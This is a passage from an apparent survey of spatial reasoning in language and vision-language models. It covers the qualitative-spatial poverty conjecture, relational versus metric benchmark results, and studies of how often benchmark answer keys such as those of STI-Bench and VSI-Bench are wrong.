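Some researchers concluded from such difficulties that relations alone can never be enough. In *Qualitative spatial reasoning*, Forbus, Nielsen and Faltings (1991) proposed the poverty conjecture, which holds that no purely qualitative, general-purpose representation of spatial properties exists. An earlier version concerned only motion. They accepted that qualitative descriptions are useful, but argued that these must be based on measurements and that people or programs have to work them out afresh for each task.

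The main example is a pair of wheels, one with a bump on its rim and the other with a notch. Whether they roll smoothly against each other depends on the sizes and shapes involved. The notch may be wide enough but the wrong shape, so the bump catches. Or the notch may fit the bump perfectly but be on a wheel that is slightly too large, so the bump misses it the next time round. Describing each wheel on its own, in words such as "has a notch", is not enough to determine whether the two will roll smoothly.

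A chain of gears shows the same weakness. If each gear in a row has slightly larger teeth than the last, every gear can mesh with its neighbour given enough play, yet the first would not mesh with the last. "Meshes with" behaves like "near" because small tolerances add up along the chain.

Forbus and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason. Any two numbers have an order, so a few statements about which quantity is larger support many conclusions about temperatures, pressures or times, but shapes in a plane have no such order. When the three tried to build a composition table for flat figures, only relations like "inside" and "equal" narrowed the possibilities much, and combining "shares a side" with "overlaps" ruled out almost nothing. They also argued from human behaviour, since people use diagrams for all but the simplest spatial problems, even when the problem is vague about sizes and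 they have to invent some for the drawing.

They built a program, CLOCK, on this principle. It started from measured outlines of a clock's parts, calculated which positions were possible, and only then grouped them into a limited set of named states. It produced the first complete qualitative simulation of a mechanical clock from first principles. Forbus's later, similarly titled *Qualitative Spatial Reasoning* reports that merging tiny or nearly touching regions cut the number of possible states from over 10,000 to 58. The merging was safe because the program still had the measurements it needed to determine what was tiny.

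Forbus also gives an example closer to what people now want from language models. A household robot can plan a route from a simple list of which rooms connect. If it is carrying a bicycle, it can't use some of those connections. Adding one number for each path, its minimum width, makes the list far more useful, but working out how to get a piano up a spiral staircase takes a lot of spatial detail.

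The conjecture remains unproved. Forbus says he has no precise definition of "purely qualitative". Part of the case for the conjecture is that years of attempts had failed. Cohn and Renz think later work "tends to refute, or at least weaken" it. They point to the many calculi that now exist for contact, direction, size, shape and distance, with composition tables that narrow down the possibilities.

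The disagreement is partly about what the conjecture means. Cohn and Renz read it as ruling out any purely qualitative spatial reasoning, and a working calculus for compass directions does refute that. Forbus and colleagues meant a single representation that would serve for every task, including deciding whether parts fit together, and separate calculi for different aspects of space don't provide that. The narrower point about fitting still stands, because deciding whether the bicycle goes through the door requires comparing its width with the door's.

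These points limit what a relational description can contain, but experiments are needed to find out how well a model reasons with the relations it is given.

### Formal relational reasoning without pictures

If training on language makes models good at relations, they should do best when the problem consists entirely of stated relations and involves no picture. Cohn and Blackwell (2026), in *QSTRBench*, tested this with nine qualitative calculi and 32 language models. Each prompt explains the relations of one calculus in English and then asks one question. There are three types:

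- Composition: given the relation of x to y and of y to z, which relations can x have to z? (1,602 questions)
- Converse: given the relation of x to y, what is the relation of y to x? (102 questions)
- Neighbours: if x or y gradually moves or changes shape, which relations can come immediately next? (102 questions)

When several relations are possible, the model must list all of them and no others. With eight base relations there are 255 possible lists, so a random guess is right less than once in 200 attempts.

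The best model, GPT-5.2 set to high reasoning effort, averaged 92% correct over three runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from January 2024, got 6%. GPT-5.2 was the newest model tested, released in December 2025.

The overall figure hides a difference between space and time. Three of the nine calculi concern time, and they supply 885 of the 1,806 questions. Working from the reported counts, GPT-5.2 got 98% of the questions about time and 86% of those about space. The breakdown is:

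| Calculus | What it covers | Questions | GPT-5.2, average correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Algebra | order of moments | 15 | 100% |
| Allen's Interval Algebra | stretches of time | 195 | 99% |
| INDU | stretches of time and which is longer | 675 | 98% |
| Cardinal Direction Calculus | compass directions | 99 | 100% |
| STAR | direction in numbered sectors | 99 | 100% |
| RCC-5 | overlap and containment | 35 | 95% |
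| RCC-8 | the same, plus contact at the edge | 80 | 95% |
| Nine-intersection model | much the same as RCC-8, defined differently | 80 | 95% |
| RCC-22 | the same, plus hollows | 528 | 78% |

Most of the gap comes from RCC-22, which also covers whether one region lies in the hollow of another, like the stool in the crook of the desk. There are few published descriptions of RCC-22 that a model might have learned from. GPT-5.2 averaged 97.5% on the other five spatial calculi.

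Neighbour questions, which involve movement, were by far the hardest. In RCC-8, GPT-5.2 got 1 of 192 composition attempts wrong, but 11 of 24 neighbour attempts. In INDU, it got 9 of 1,875 composition attempts wrong, and 31 of 75 neighbour attempts. This is the closest a purely verbal test comes to comparing static relations with imagined change, and the model did far better on static relations. Some of the difference may be a matter of convention. In a similar set of errors by GPT-5 on RCC-8, 9 of 13 involved wrongly including or omitting "equal". Composition tables also appear in many papers, while neighbour relations often appear as diagrams, which a model learning from text may not absorb.

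Cohn and Blackwell left distance calculi out of QSTRBench because their composition tables are "uninteresting". This may be because, as with the chain of "near", most combinations of distances rule out few answers. QSTRBench can therefore show that a model is good at relations, but not that it is better at relations than at distances.

The results also cast doubt on the idea that the skill comes from fluency with spatial words. GPT-5.1 scored only 22%, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both scored about 90% at their default settings. GPT-5.1 answered almost immediately, but the other two worked through the problems. It wrote an average of 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, compared with 4,149 for GPT-5 and 1,845 for GPT-5.2. If familiarity with words like "inside" and "touching" were enough, GPT-5.1 should have scored much higher.

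Older models also failed at inferences that ordinary speakers would find obvious. Given that x is a proper part of y and y is a proper part of z, GPT-4o answered that x might equal z. It also made a mistake in working out how x relates to z when x is north of y and y is north of z.

In extended tests of o1, Cohn and Blackwell varied how they presented the relations. Replacing the names with invented words generally made little difference. Swapping the names of RCC-8 relations, so that a familiar label had the wrong definition, left accuracy at 80%, and omitting the definitions left it at 81%. The model could therefore use definitions from either its training or the prompt. Accuracy fell to 53% when the prompt combined invented names with small diagrams made of typed characters. That fits the idea that verbal description suits these models, though o1 had probably seen few such diagrams in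 training.

StepGame uses chains of stated directions to separate understanding one relation from combining several. Its early scores are hard to interpret. Li, Hogg and Cohn found in 2024 that faulty templates had turned some relations into the wrong English sentences, and researchers later noticed that problems labelled as ten steps can often be solved in fewer. DecompSR, a 2025 successor, corrects some of these faults and extends the chains to 100 steps. According to Cohn and Blackwell, every model tested on DecompSR still got worse as the chains grew longer.

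Models do much better on StepGame if they only translate the sentences into logical notation and leave the inference to a conventional program. So they can read statements like "A is above B" well enough, but lose accuracy when combining them. Translation doesn't fully solve the problem, because one mistake makes the whole chain wrong. A model that translates 99% of statements correctly will get ten statements all right about 90% of the time, but 100 statements all right only about 37% of the time.

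Existing programs such as GQR and SparQ can't read English, but they would score 100% on the calculi in QSTRBench if somebody translated the questions for them. Even a model that scores 92% therefore does worse than tools more than a decade older.

### Numbers are part of language too

Language has numbers as well as relational words, which is the obvious objection to the claim that it suits relations. "The mug is 38 cm from the laptop" is an English sentence, and a list of coordinates is text. Talmy's argument concerned prepositions and other grammatical words, but a speaker who also uses nouns, numerals and a few sentences can describe a scene as exactly as needed. Digits are discrete and can express a distance to any precision, so Liu and colleagues' point that models handle discrete tokens while space is continuous does not answer the objection.

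Two studies from 2026 allow a test of the objection because their texts contain measurements. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SiT-Bench, which has 3,892 questions about scenes described in words, including distances in metres, angles and directions of view. Some of the scenes come from images of streets, rooms, game worlds and robots at work, which models turned into captions and questions. Others come from existing visual benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then discarded questions whose answers were stated in the caption or could not be worked out from it, and human experts reviewed the rest.

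The questions often require several steps. In one, the solver reads a description of what is visible in each direction from a single spot and has to count the objects. The solver must notice that a mixer in the middle of the north view may be the same one that appears at the left of the east view.

Humans scored 74.4% overall, the best model (Gemini 3 Flash) 59.5%, and random guessing 27.3%. The results for individual tasks don't follow the division between relations and quantities:

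| Task | Chance | Humans | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth and distance | 25 | 77.7 | 76.7 |
| Movement of the observer or of objects | 50 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Judging compass directions | 25 | 81.2 | 57.6 |
| Mental rotation | 25 | 68.0 | 45.0 |
| Counting objects across several views | 25 | 73.4 | 38.9 |

Gemini 3 Flash matched humans on depth and distance but fell well short of them on direction, which has a purely relational answer. If language models were best at relations, it should have come closer to humans on direction than on depth and distance. But the comparison is loose because the tasks use different scenes and are not matched for difficulty. The benchmark also provides little evidence about absolute measurement, since Guo and colleagues excluded tasks such as estimating a distance or an object's size when they adapted the visual benchmarks.

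Reasoning before answering helped here as well, raising Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 37.9% to 45.0%. Guo and colleagues also found that vision-language models beat the language models they were built on, even when given only text. They infer that training on images gives a model a better grasp of spatial words. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 pair, the advantage was 4.2 points when both answered directly but 0.6 points when both reasoned first, so the text-only model could mostly make up for its lack of image training by reasoning.

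*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* compares relations and coordinates with more closely matched problems. Each relational problem chains three to ten stated relations. Each "spatial program" starts from a point at (0, 0, 0) and applies two to ten operations, such as moving, rotating or reflecting, and the model has to work out where the point ends up. Both sets are multiple-choice, and the model has to answer with a single token, without writing out its reasoning. In a third set, the model follows a series of turns and says which way it is facing. Each set has 200 test questions in each of three languages.

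The models were small, and one of them, Llama 3 8B, scored so far below chance (0 to 4%) that it had probably failed to answer in the required form. The results for the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B are more informative. In English, the base version got 50% on relations and 55.5% on spatial programs, a gap that could be due to chance. The version trained to follow instructions got 49% and 62%, a larger gap that is probably not due to chance. Both versions also did better on the programs than on the relations in Chinese and Arabic. Scores on facing direction were close to chance throughout, at 23 to 28%.

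In these results, small language models did at least as well with coordinates as with relational words, which contradicts the simple form of the claim about models. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* responds that success on the programs partly reflects skill at arithmetic and not a separate spatial ability. Its evidence is that many of the failures on the programs were arithmetic slips. This is weak support, because setting those failures aside would raise the program score and widen the lead over relations.

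The study also trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a model's internal activity. In the instruction-trained Qwen model working in English, the probe explained about 37% of the variation in relative position on the relational problems. On the programs, it explained 40% of the variation in coordinates according to the main results table, but about 25% according to the text. In both cases the signal was strongest in the middle layers and faded towards the layers that produce the answer. Replacing the middle layers' activity during a program with the activity for a different position shifted the answers towards that position. The model was therefore using some imprecise internal record of position, whether the prompt had supplied words or numbers.

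A better reply to the objection than the one about arithmetic is that a sentence can say the mug is 38 cm from the laptop only if somebody has already measured the distance. SiT-Bench and the spatial programs give the model numbers to calculate with, whereas a metric question about a photograph requires it to estimate the distance first. A model could therefore be excellent at both kinds of text-only problem and still be unable to estimate how far the mug in a photograph is from the laptop.

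## How questions and answer keys are made, and how often the keys are wrong

Relational questions may also dominate because they take less work to write and score. Somebody has to measure a distance before a benchmark can include a question about it, but a person can look at a photograph, write "Is the mug to the left of the laptop?" and record the answer at once. A program can then score a model's reply by comparing two words. This could be true even if relations are no easier for models than distances.

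People judge relations by eye far better than they judge distances. Wu and colleagues gave people 270 questions from OpenBench. The participants answered 83% of the relative-direction questions correctly, but their distance estimates had a mean relative accuracy of only 0.39. The two scores aren't comparable, but an answer key made from such distance estimates would be too inaccurate to use.

The same paper lists where earlier benchmarks got their distances. All six benchmarks with metric questions about static scenes took them from existing 3D scans or driving recordings, from depth that a program had estimated from a single picture, or from both. Four of the six benchmarks listed as purely relational have no source of distances. This fits the cost explanation, but designers who weren't interested in distances would also have had no reason to measure them.

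Relational questions don't always take less work to make than metric ones, though. For *OmniSpatial*, six trained annotators labelled the questions and cross-checked one another's work, reaching an agreement of 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The training set SPAR-7M, described by Mallahnezhad and colleagues, has seven million question-answer pairs of 33 types, all computed from existing 3D scenes. Once a room has been scanned, a question about metres takes no more work to generate than one about left and right.

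Cost alone does not explain why relational questions dominate. VSI-Bench, which is built from scans, has plenty of metric questions. EmbSpatial-Bench also relies on existing 3D annotations, according to *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of VSI-Bench, but all its questions are relational.

### From a scene to a question

Mallahnezhad and colleagues describe a sequence of steps that most spatial datasets share. Their survey concerns data for training models, but some of the datasets come with benchmarks, and benchmark designers use much the same methods. For the desk, the steps would be:

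1. Take an existing photograph, video or 3D scan. Few teams collect new material.
2. Run a program that draws a box around each object, and another that marks which pixels belong to it (a mask).
3. Find each pixel's distance from the camera (its depth), either from a sensor or by having a program estimate it from the picture.
4. Combine the masks, depths and camera position to place each object in three dimensions.
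5. Apply a rule to those positions, such as "compare the two depths" or "calculate the distance", and put the result into a template. The answer therefore exists before the question does.
6. Reword the questions with a language model if they sound stilted, and have people check some or all of them.

A rule can only produce answers from information recorded in an earlier step, so the source data limits the possible questions. SpaRE, one of the training sets in the survey, starts with image captions, keeps only those with explicit spatial information, and uses a language model to write questions from them. Few captions give a distance in centimetres, so a pipeline like this will mostly produce relational questions. SpatialVLM instead reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from internet photographs, and its 38 question types include both relations and quantities.

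Mallahnezhad and colleagues warn that errors in estimated geometry can carry over into the annotations. The damage depends on the kind of question.

### What a 20 cm error does

Suppose the mug is 1.0 m from the camera and the laptop 1.6 m, measured straight ahead, and the two are 0.1 m apart sideways. The true distance between them is

$$d = \sqrt{(1.6-1.0)^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.61 \text{ m}$$

The table shows how the key changes if the depth program places the laptop 20 cm too near or too far. The last two columns show how a model would score if it always gave the true distance, 0.61 m.

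| Laptop's depth in the data | "The mug is in front of the laptop" | Distance in the key | Mean relative accuracy | Within 25% of the key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m | true | 0.41 m | 0.1 | no |
| 1.6 m (correct) | true | 0.61 m | 1.0 | yes |
| 1.8 m | true | 0.81 m | 0.6 | yes |

The relational answer would change only if the laptop's depth were wrong by more than 60 cm. A "left of" answer, from the camera's viewpoint, is even less likely to be wrong, because it can be read from the image without estimating depth.

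If the laptop were 1.1 m away instead of 1.6 m, the same 20 cm error could put it in front of the mug. Designers can make relational keys more reliable by discarding such close cases. *MindEdit-Bench* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) built questions from three smartphone photographs of a room. It divided the compass into eight 45-degree directions and kept only answers within 10 degrees of the centre of a direction, which rules out more than half of all possible angles. It also dropped distances within 15 cm of the boundary between two ranges, such as "1–2 m" and "2–3 m". Questions that ask for a number can't be protected this way, because any error in depth changes the answer.

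Small errors in position can cause large errors in speed when the time interval is short. A mug that slides 30 cm in half a second has a speed of 0.6 m/s. If the data put its final position 10 cm too far along, the speed in the answer key would be 0.8 m/s. Over five seconds, the same 10 cm error would change the speed by only 0.02 m/s. In both cases, the error would not change the answer to "Did the mug move towards the laptop?"

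### Instruments for distance and motion

A small object near the camera and a large one further away can produce the same picture, so depth estimated from a single photograph is a poor basis for a metric key. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by recording their own videos. Operators pushed a cart carrying a pair of cameras, a laser scanner, motion sensors and GPS through more than 200 outdoor places, including university campuses and parks. Software worked out the camera's position in each frame from the paired images and the motion sensors, while the laser measured depth. Other programs tracked each object from frame to frame to find its path in three dimensions, and calculated its speed from that path. Terabytes of recordings yielded about 20 hours of usable video.

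In a simulated scene, nobody has to measure anything, because the program that draws the scene already stores every object's position. RoboPoint, a training set for robots, uses simulated scenes. But a model may do better or worse on simulated rooms than on real ones.

Designers can't measure the outcome of an imagined movement, so they have to calculate it. Yu and colleagues moved or rotated an object inside their 3D reconstruction of the room and recalculated its position. To decide whether it would still be visible from another viewpoint, they calculated how much of it other objects would hide. They counted it as visible if more than 50% showed and hidden if less than 15% did, and discarded cases in between.

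### Scoring a number

Relational answers are also simpler to score. Mallahnezhad and colleagues compare the evaluations in 28 works that train models on spatial data. All 27 works that include questions with categorical answers, such as left or right, score them by accuracy. Only 17 include metric answers, and their scoring methods vary. Seven use mean relative accuracy, and five accept answers within a band around the true value, such as 25% on either side. Three use another language model as a judge, without reporting how often it agrees with people. The other two use plain accuracy, and one of them also measures a robot's success at a task.

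Another reason some designers avoid numbers is that numerical scoring may confuse skill at predicting numbers with the ability to reason about space and time, according to *ViSTR-Bench* (2026). STI-Bench shows that multiple choice doesn't remove this problem.

### STI-Bench and its faults

*STI-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few benchmarks with questions about measured movement. It uses more than 300 videos from three existing datasets: ScanNet (room scans), Waymo (driving) and Omni6DPose (objects on desks). Li, Zhang and colleagues computed the answers from the positions in those datasets, and language models wrote the object descriptions, the questions and the wrong options. People then filtered the results in several rounds and reviewed samples. Each of the 2,064 questions has five options, so the chance level is 20%.

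The ten models that Li and colleagues tested averaged 49% on spatial relations, 34% on speed and acceleration, 30% on sizes and distances, and 25% on displacement and path length. Every model did better on relations than on any of the other three. At face value, this is strong evidence that relational questions are easier.

Sun, Rajaraman and colleagues (2026), in *RESTI*, traced every question back to the source data and recalculated the answers wherever they could. Less than a third of the original answers stood unchanged:

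| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer confirmed | 652 | 31.6% |
| Original answer wrong, now corrected | 547 | 26.5% |
| Original definition missing or unusable, answer worked out afresh | 583 | 28.2% |
| Question dropped | 282 | 13.7% |

Some errors affected whole tasks. One task asks for an object's position relative to the camera. ScanNet uses different axes for objects and the camera, and the original calculation for these videos mixed them without converting. The recorded object centres were typically 2.61 m from the nearest real object, and one table was 9.15 m from where it should have been. Another task asks how far the camera turned between the start and end of a video, but the key measured the angle in a vertical plane, so tilting the camera up or down changed the answer. For one video, the key was −162.97 degrees, while the actual turn was +146.81 degrees.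 In the driving videos, 90 of the 121 camera positions that Sun and colleagues kept in the repaired benchmark came from the wrong moment.

Other questions were unclear. Sun and colleagues found 287 questions about the camera's position that did not specify a time, and 110 about motion that named two possible subjects. "Average speed" was also ambiguous. If someone carries a camera 10 m around a room in 10 seconds and returns to the starting point, its average speed is 1 m/s measured along the path, but zero measured by the distance between start and finish. The keys for 115 questions about ScanNet videos used the second definition without stating it.

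In 1,014 questions (49%), the option marked as correct did not match the exact answer stored with the question. The share of wrong keys is lower, because some mismatches came from incompatible formats or coarser rounding. In 173 questions, the numbers differed by more than rounding could explain, and another 315 mismatches involved complex records of positions and orientations.

Some answers could also be guessed from the options. On the 1,129 questions answered by a single number, always choosing the middle value would score 46.9% without watching the video. That is higher than any of the ten models scored on sizes, displacement or speed, so the models probably weren't using this shortcut. Sun and colleagues made a similar mistake in an early version of their repair. They placed two wrong angles on each side of the right one, at equal spacing, so the option nearest the average was correct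 in all 185 questions.

Sun and colleagues did not retest any models, but a rough calculation shows how much the faulty keys could matter. Suppose a model matches a wrong key only by luck, one time in five. If a share $e$ of the keys is wrong, a model that answers a share $a$ of sound questions correctly will score

$$s = (1-e)\,a + 0.2\,e$$

Models average 49% on relations and 34% on speeds. If they were equally good at both and all the relation keys were correct, 52% of the speed keys would have to be wrong to explain the gap. The figure would be 65% for sizes and distances, and 82% for displacement. Of the 115 ScanNet questions about average speed, 37 (32%) needed a new answer. If 32% of all speed keys were wrong, correcting them would raise the models' average on speeds from 34% to about 41%, closing less than half of the gap.

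The spacing of the options accounts for some of the rest, because numerical options can be set close together and "left" and "right" can't. For indoor videos, Li and colleagues set the gap between the right answer and the nearest wrong one at 5 to 50 cm, using a formula that favours small gaps and puts about 60% of them under 20 cm.

### VSI-Bench, rebuilt by hand

VSI-Bench takes its answer keys from scans of rooms. *ReVSI* found that the scans omitted or mislabelled some objects that are plain to see in the videos, and distorted others. Some doors and windows had physically implausible heights. *ReVSI* checked the counting, object size and room size tasks question by question and found errors in each.

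A further problem has nothing to do with the scans. The keys assume that a model sees the whole video, but many models receive only 16 to 64 still frames, which may not include the objects in the question. The share of questions that remain valid, if all were valid for the full video, depends on the task:

| Task | Objects in the question | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
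| Size of an object | 1 | 86% | 96% | 98% |
| Distance between two objects | 2 | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| Direction of an object from a given spot | 3 | 70% | 90% | 96% |
| Which object is closest | 5 | 54% | 80% | 92% |

The relational questions fare worse than the metric ones, probably because they mention more objects.

For the new benchmark, the team redrew the boxes and room outlines by hand in 381 scenes and wrote new questions, with separate answer keys for each number of frames. They then tested models on both versions. The next table gives the average scores of seven models (GPT-5.2, two versions of Gemini 3, two of Qwen3-VL and two of InternVL3.5) and the score for always choosing the most frequent answer. The first three tasks use mean relative accuracy, shown out of 100, and the last two use accuracy.

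| Task | Most frequent answer, VSI-Bench → ReVSI | Seven models, VSI-Bench → ReVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two objects | 32.0 → 40.1 | 42.1 → 54.5 |
| Size of an object | 29.9 → 17.4 | 72.2 → 72.1 |
| Size of a room | 33.1 → 20.9 | 59.7 → 53.5 |
| Which object is closest (or, in ReVSI, farthest) | 25.1 → 25.8 | 58.3 → 56.3 |
| Direction of an object from a given spot | 47.9 → 31.9 | 54.1 → 42.1 |

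Distances and directions almost exactly swapped scores. But the score from always giving the most frequent answer also rose for distances and fell for directions, so much of the swap reflects how easy the questions were to guess. ReVSI has no distances under 1 m, where mean relative accuracy penalizes a given error most. An error of 20 cm is 25% of 0.8 m but 5% of 4 m. For directions, ReVSI drops the easy two-option questions and adds some in which the solver faces away from an object instead of towards it. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 50.0% when facing the object and 17.9% when facing away, which is worse than guessing. Because the questions changed along with the keys, the differences in score don't isolate the effect of wrong keys, but they show that a ranking of tasks by difficulty can reverse when the same kinds of question are written differently.

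The ranking of models also changed. Qwen3-VL-32B ranked first of the seven on VSI-Bench with 61.8, but fourth on ReVSI with 53.3. Gemini 3 Pro moved from third to first with nearly the same score (60.5 and 60.9), and GPT-5.2 rose from last to fifth. To save money, the team tested the Gemini models and GPT-5.2 on only about a sixth of the questions, so small differences between them mean little.

Models trained specially on spatial data lost some or all of their advantage on ReVSI. VST-7B beat its base model by 32.6 points on VSI-Bench but by only 13.8 on ReVSI. SpaceR went from 5.8 points ahead of its base model to 3.4 behind. The team attributes this partly to the models having learned from data made the same way as VSI-Bench, with the same kinds of errors.

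### Faults in relational keys

Relational keys are less vulnerable to depth errors, but they can be wrong even with perfect measurements if the question doesn't state a frame of reference. People do not share a default frame. For *Rel3D* (2020), workers arranged objects in a 3D scene to match phrases such as "person to the left of car", without being told whose left to use. Whether they used the viewer's perspective or the object's own varied with both the object and the relation, so no single convention would give a key that everyone accepts.

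Benchmark designers handle ambiguous frames of reference in different ways. In *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (2022), annotators marked a statement as true if it held in either the viewer's frame or the object's own. If a plant is left of a bench from the viewer's position but on the bench's own right, both "left of" and "right of" count as true, and a model that always takes the viewer's position will get one of them wrong. The paper argues that enforcing one frame would be difficult and would restrict the data unnaturally.

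*Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) instead fixes the camera's viewpoint and leaves people out of the pictures, so "left" can't be read as a pictured person's own left. It also makes vague words comparative. Given two pictures and the caption "scissors close to the door", the correct picture is the one in which the scissors are closer to the door.

A question can state the viewpoint and still be ambiguous. In VSI-Bench questions that begin "If I am standing by the bed", the bed is large enough that the answer can depend on which side the person stands. ReVSI excludes starting objects that cover more than one square metre of floor.

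Blurred pictures and careless labels can affect questions of any kind. In *DatBench* (2026), the company DatologyAI discarded 42% of the questions in a benchmark about driving scenes because the labels were wrong or the pictures were too poor for a person to recognise the object.

Outside spatial benchmarks, numerical keys are disputed more often than yes/no keys but less often than other keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined 50,000 questions from VQA v2, a general test about photographs for which ten people answered each question. It counts an official answer as disputed if at most four of the ten gave it. By that measure, 20% of numerical answers were disputed, compared with 0.2% of yes/no answers and 34% of all others. Among the questions that every model failed, the figures were 52%, 1% and 79%. The low yes/no figures are little evidence that those keys are reliable, because with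 only two possible answers, one nearly always gets at least five of the ten votes.

MindEdit-Bench allows a closer comparison, because Yu and colleagues had people check all 1,172 questions from their pipeline before release. The reviewers rejected 169 (14.4%) as unclear, usually because several similar objects fitted the description, and corrected the keys of 245 (20.9%). The following table gives the share of wrong keys among the questions that were clear:

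| Task | Form of the answer | Keys corrected |
|---|---|---|
| How the camera moved between two photographs | direction words | 60 of 180 (33%) |
| Which two objects are closest together | a pair of objects | 41 of 135 (30%) |
| Where an object is from an imagined viewpoint, one photograph | direction and range of distance | 41 of 167 (25%) |
| Where an object would be after an imagined move | direction and range of distance | 42 of 177 (24%) |
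| Which imagined move would hide or reveal an object | a move | 30 of 169 (18%) |
| Where an object is from an imagined viewpoint, several photographs | direction and range of distance | 31 of 175 (18%) |

The two tasks with the most wrong keys have answers that contain no distances. One is to find the closest pair of objects. This is a relational question, but its key depends on comparing estimated distances, and Yu and colleagues chose about half of the wrong options from pairs that were nearly as close. The other is to identify the camera's movement. The cut-off was 20 cm, so the pipeline labelled a shift of 21 cm to the left as "left" and one of 19 cm as "negligible". A depth error of a couple of centimetres is enough to change the label.

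## Relational, metric and dynamic questions compared on the same scenes

By mid-2025, the strongest models had little room to improve on some older relational tests. *OmniSpatial* reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored above 90% on EmbSpatial-Bench, whose questions are all relational, and on SpatialBot-Bench, a smaller set of 360 questions. Those scores suggest that relational questions are easy.

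On OmniSpatial, o3 did worse on questions that required a change of viewpoint than on questions about motion. Across the test set of about 1,500 questions, o3 scored just over 56% and people scored 93%. On questions posed from the camera's viewpoint, o3 got 77% and people 99%. On questions about motion, o3 got 66% and people 96%. On questions posed from the viewpoint of somebody or something else in the scene, o3 got 48% and people 94%.

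This comparison is loose because each kind of question used different pictures. Some motion questions use frames from videos of hands handling objects, while others come from driving tests. A complex question about a clear photograph may be easier to answer than a simple one about a crowded street. Several teams have reduced this problem by asking different kinds of questions about the same scenes.

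### Eight tasks about the same rooms

VSI-Bench has eight tasks, all based on the same collection of videos of rooms. Three are metric, two are relational, and the other three cover counting, route planning and the order in which objects appear.

*On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for more than a dozen multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which include vision-language models. The table gives the metric and relational scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5, both from 2025, and for always choosing the most frequent answer, a baseline that Yang and colleagues reported when they introduced VSI-Bench. Metric tasks are scored by mean relative accuracy, shown out of 100, and relational tasks by accuracy.

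| Task | Kind | Most frequent answer | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of an object | metric | 29.9 | 68.0 | 71.3 |
| Size of the room | metric | 33.1 | 55.5 | 51.7 |
| Distance between two objects | metric | 32.0 | 36.6 | 35.6 |
| Which object is closest | relational | 25.1 | 49.9 | 58.9 |
| Direction from a given spot | relational | 47.9 | 47.4 | 42.4 |

In these results, relational questions were not easier than metric ones. GPT-5 averaged 49 on the two relational tasks and 53 on the three metric tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 51 and 53. The highest and lowest scores were both on metric tasks.

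Compared with a program that always gives the most frequent answer, both models did worst on the direction task, where neither beat the program. They beat it by only 4 or 5 points on distances, but by about 40 points on object sizes. Object sizes may be a special case because a model can know how long a bed usually is without measuring the one in the video.

Newer models score higher, but the pattern is much the same. Averaged across the seven models in the *ReVSI* comparison, scores fall in the same order as GPT-5's, with object size highest and distance lowest.

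SPAR-Bench allows a comparison with people. Zhang and colleagues give human scores on a small version of it, along with those of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model. SPAR-Bench has several tasks of each kind, and the following figures are averages across tasks:

| Kind of question | Tasks | Humans | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a depth or distance | 8 | 55.3 | 29.3 | 35.4 |
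| Which object is closer or farther | 2 | 87.0 | 64.0 | 74.0 |
| How objects lie relative to one another | 3 | 80.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 |
| The same, from an imagined viewpoint | 4 | 67.5 | 32.0 | 30.5 |

People, GPT-4o and Qwen were all much better at comparing distances than at estimating them. Both models scored highest, and came closest to people, when comparing distances. They were furthest behind people when judging relations from an imagined viewpoint, by 36 points for GPT-4o and 37 for Qwen. Comparing distances and judging relations from an imagined viewpoint both have relational answers, so a benchmark's average for "relational questions" would depend on how many of each it contains.

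### Three meanings of "easier"

One kind of question can be considered easier than another if models score higher on it, beat guessing by more, or come closer to human performance. Results from OpenBench show that these three measures can disagree.

Wu and colleagues based all nine OpenBench tasks on the same pool of recordings, made outdoors and in large shopping malls. Each clip lasts 15 to 30 seconds. Numbered tags mark the relevant objects, so a model doesn't have to work out which of several identical street lamps a question is about. The models had to reply with only a letter or a number. Most of them received 32 still frames, but Gemini 2.5 Pro received the whole video.

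People answered 270 of the 8,736 questions, and Wu and colleagues also report Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on those 270. Chance is 25% on the relational questions, which have four options, and Wu and colleagues set it at zero for the numerical questions.

| Task | Tier | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Points above chance | Points below humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closest | relational | 85.7 | 53.1 | 28.1 | 32.6 |
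| Direction from a given spot | relational | 83.3 | 23.1 | −1.9 | 60.2 |
| Whether the camera went straight or turned | relational | 73.7 | 46.7 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Distance from the camera | static metric | 43.9 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 4.2 |
| Distance between two objects | static metric | 39.2 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 5.4 |
| Number of objects within a given distance | static metric | 67.5 | 40.3 | 40.3 | 27.2 |
| How far an object moved | kinematic | 42.9 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 20.7 |
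| Speed of an object | kinematic | 65.8 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 38.0 |
| How far the camera travelled | kinematic | 66.8 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 26.8 |

Each measure picks out a different task as the easiest. By raw score, it is finding the closest object (53.1). By margin over chance, it is counting objects within a given distance (40.3 points). By the gap to humans, it is judging an object's distance from the camera (4.2 points). Averaging the three tasks in each tier gives:

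| Tier | Raw score | Points above chance | Points below humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | 41.0 | 16.0 | 39.9 |
| Static metric | 37.9 | 37.9 | 12.3 |
| Kinematic | 30.0 | 30.0 | 28.5 |

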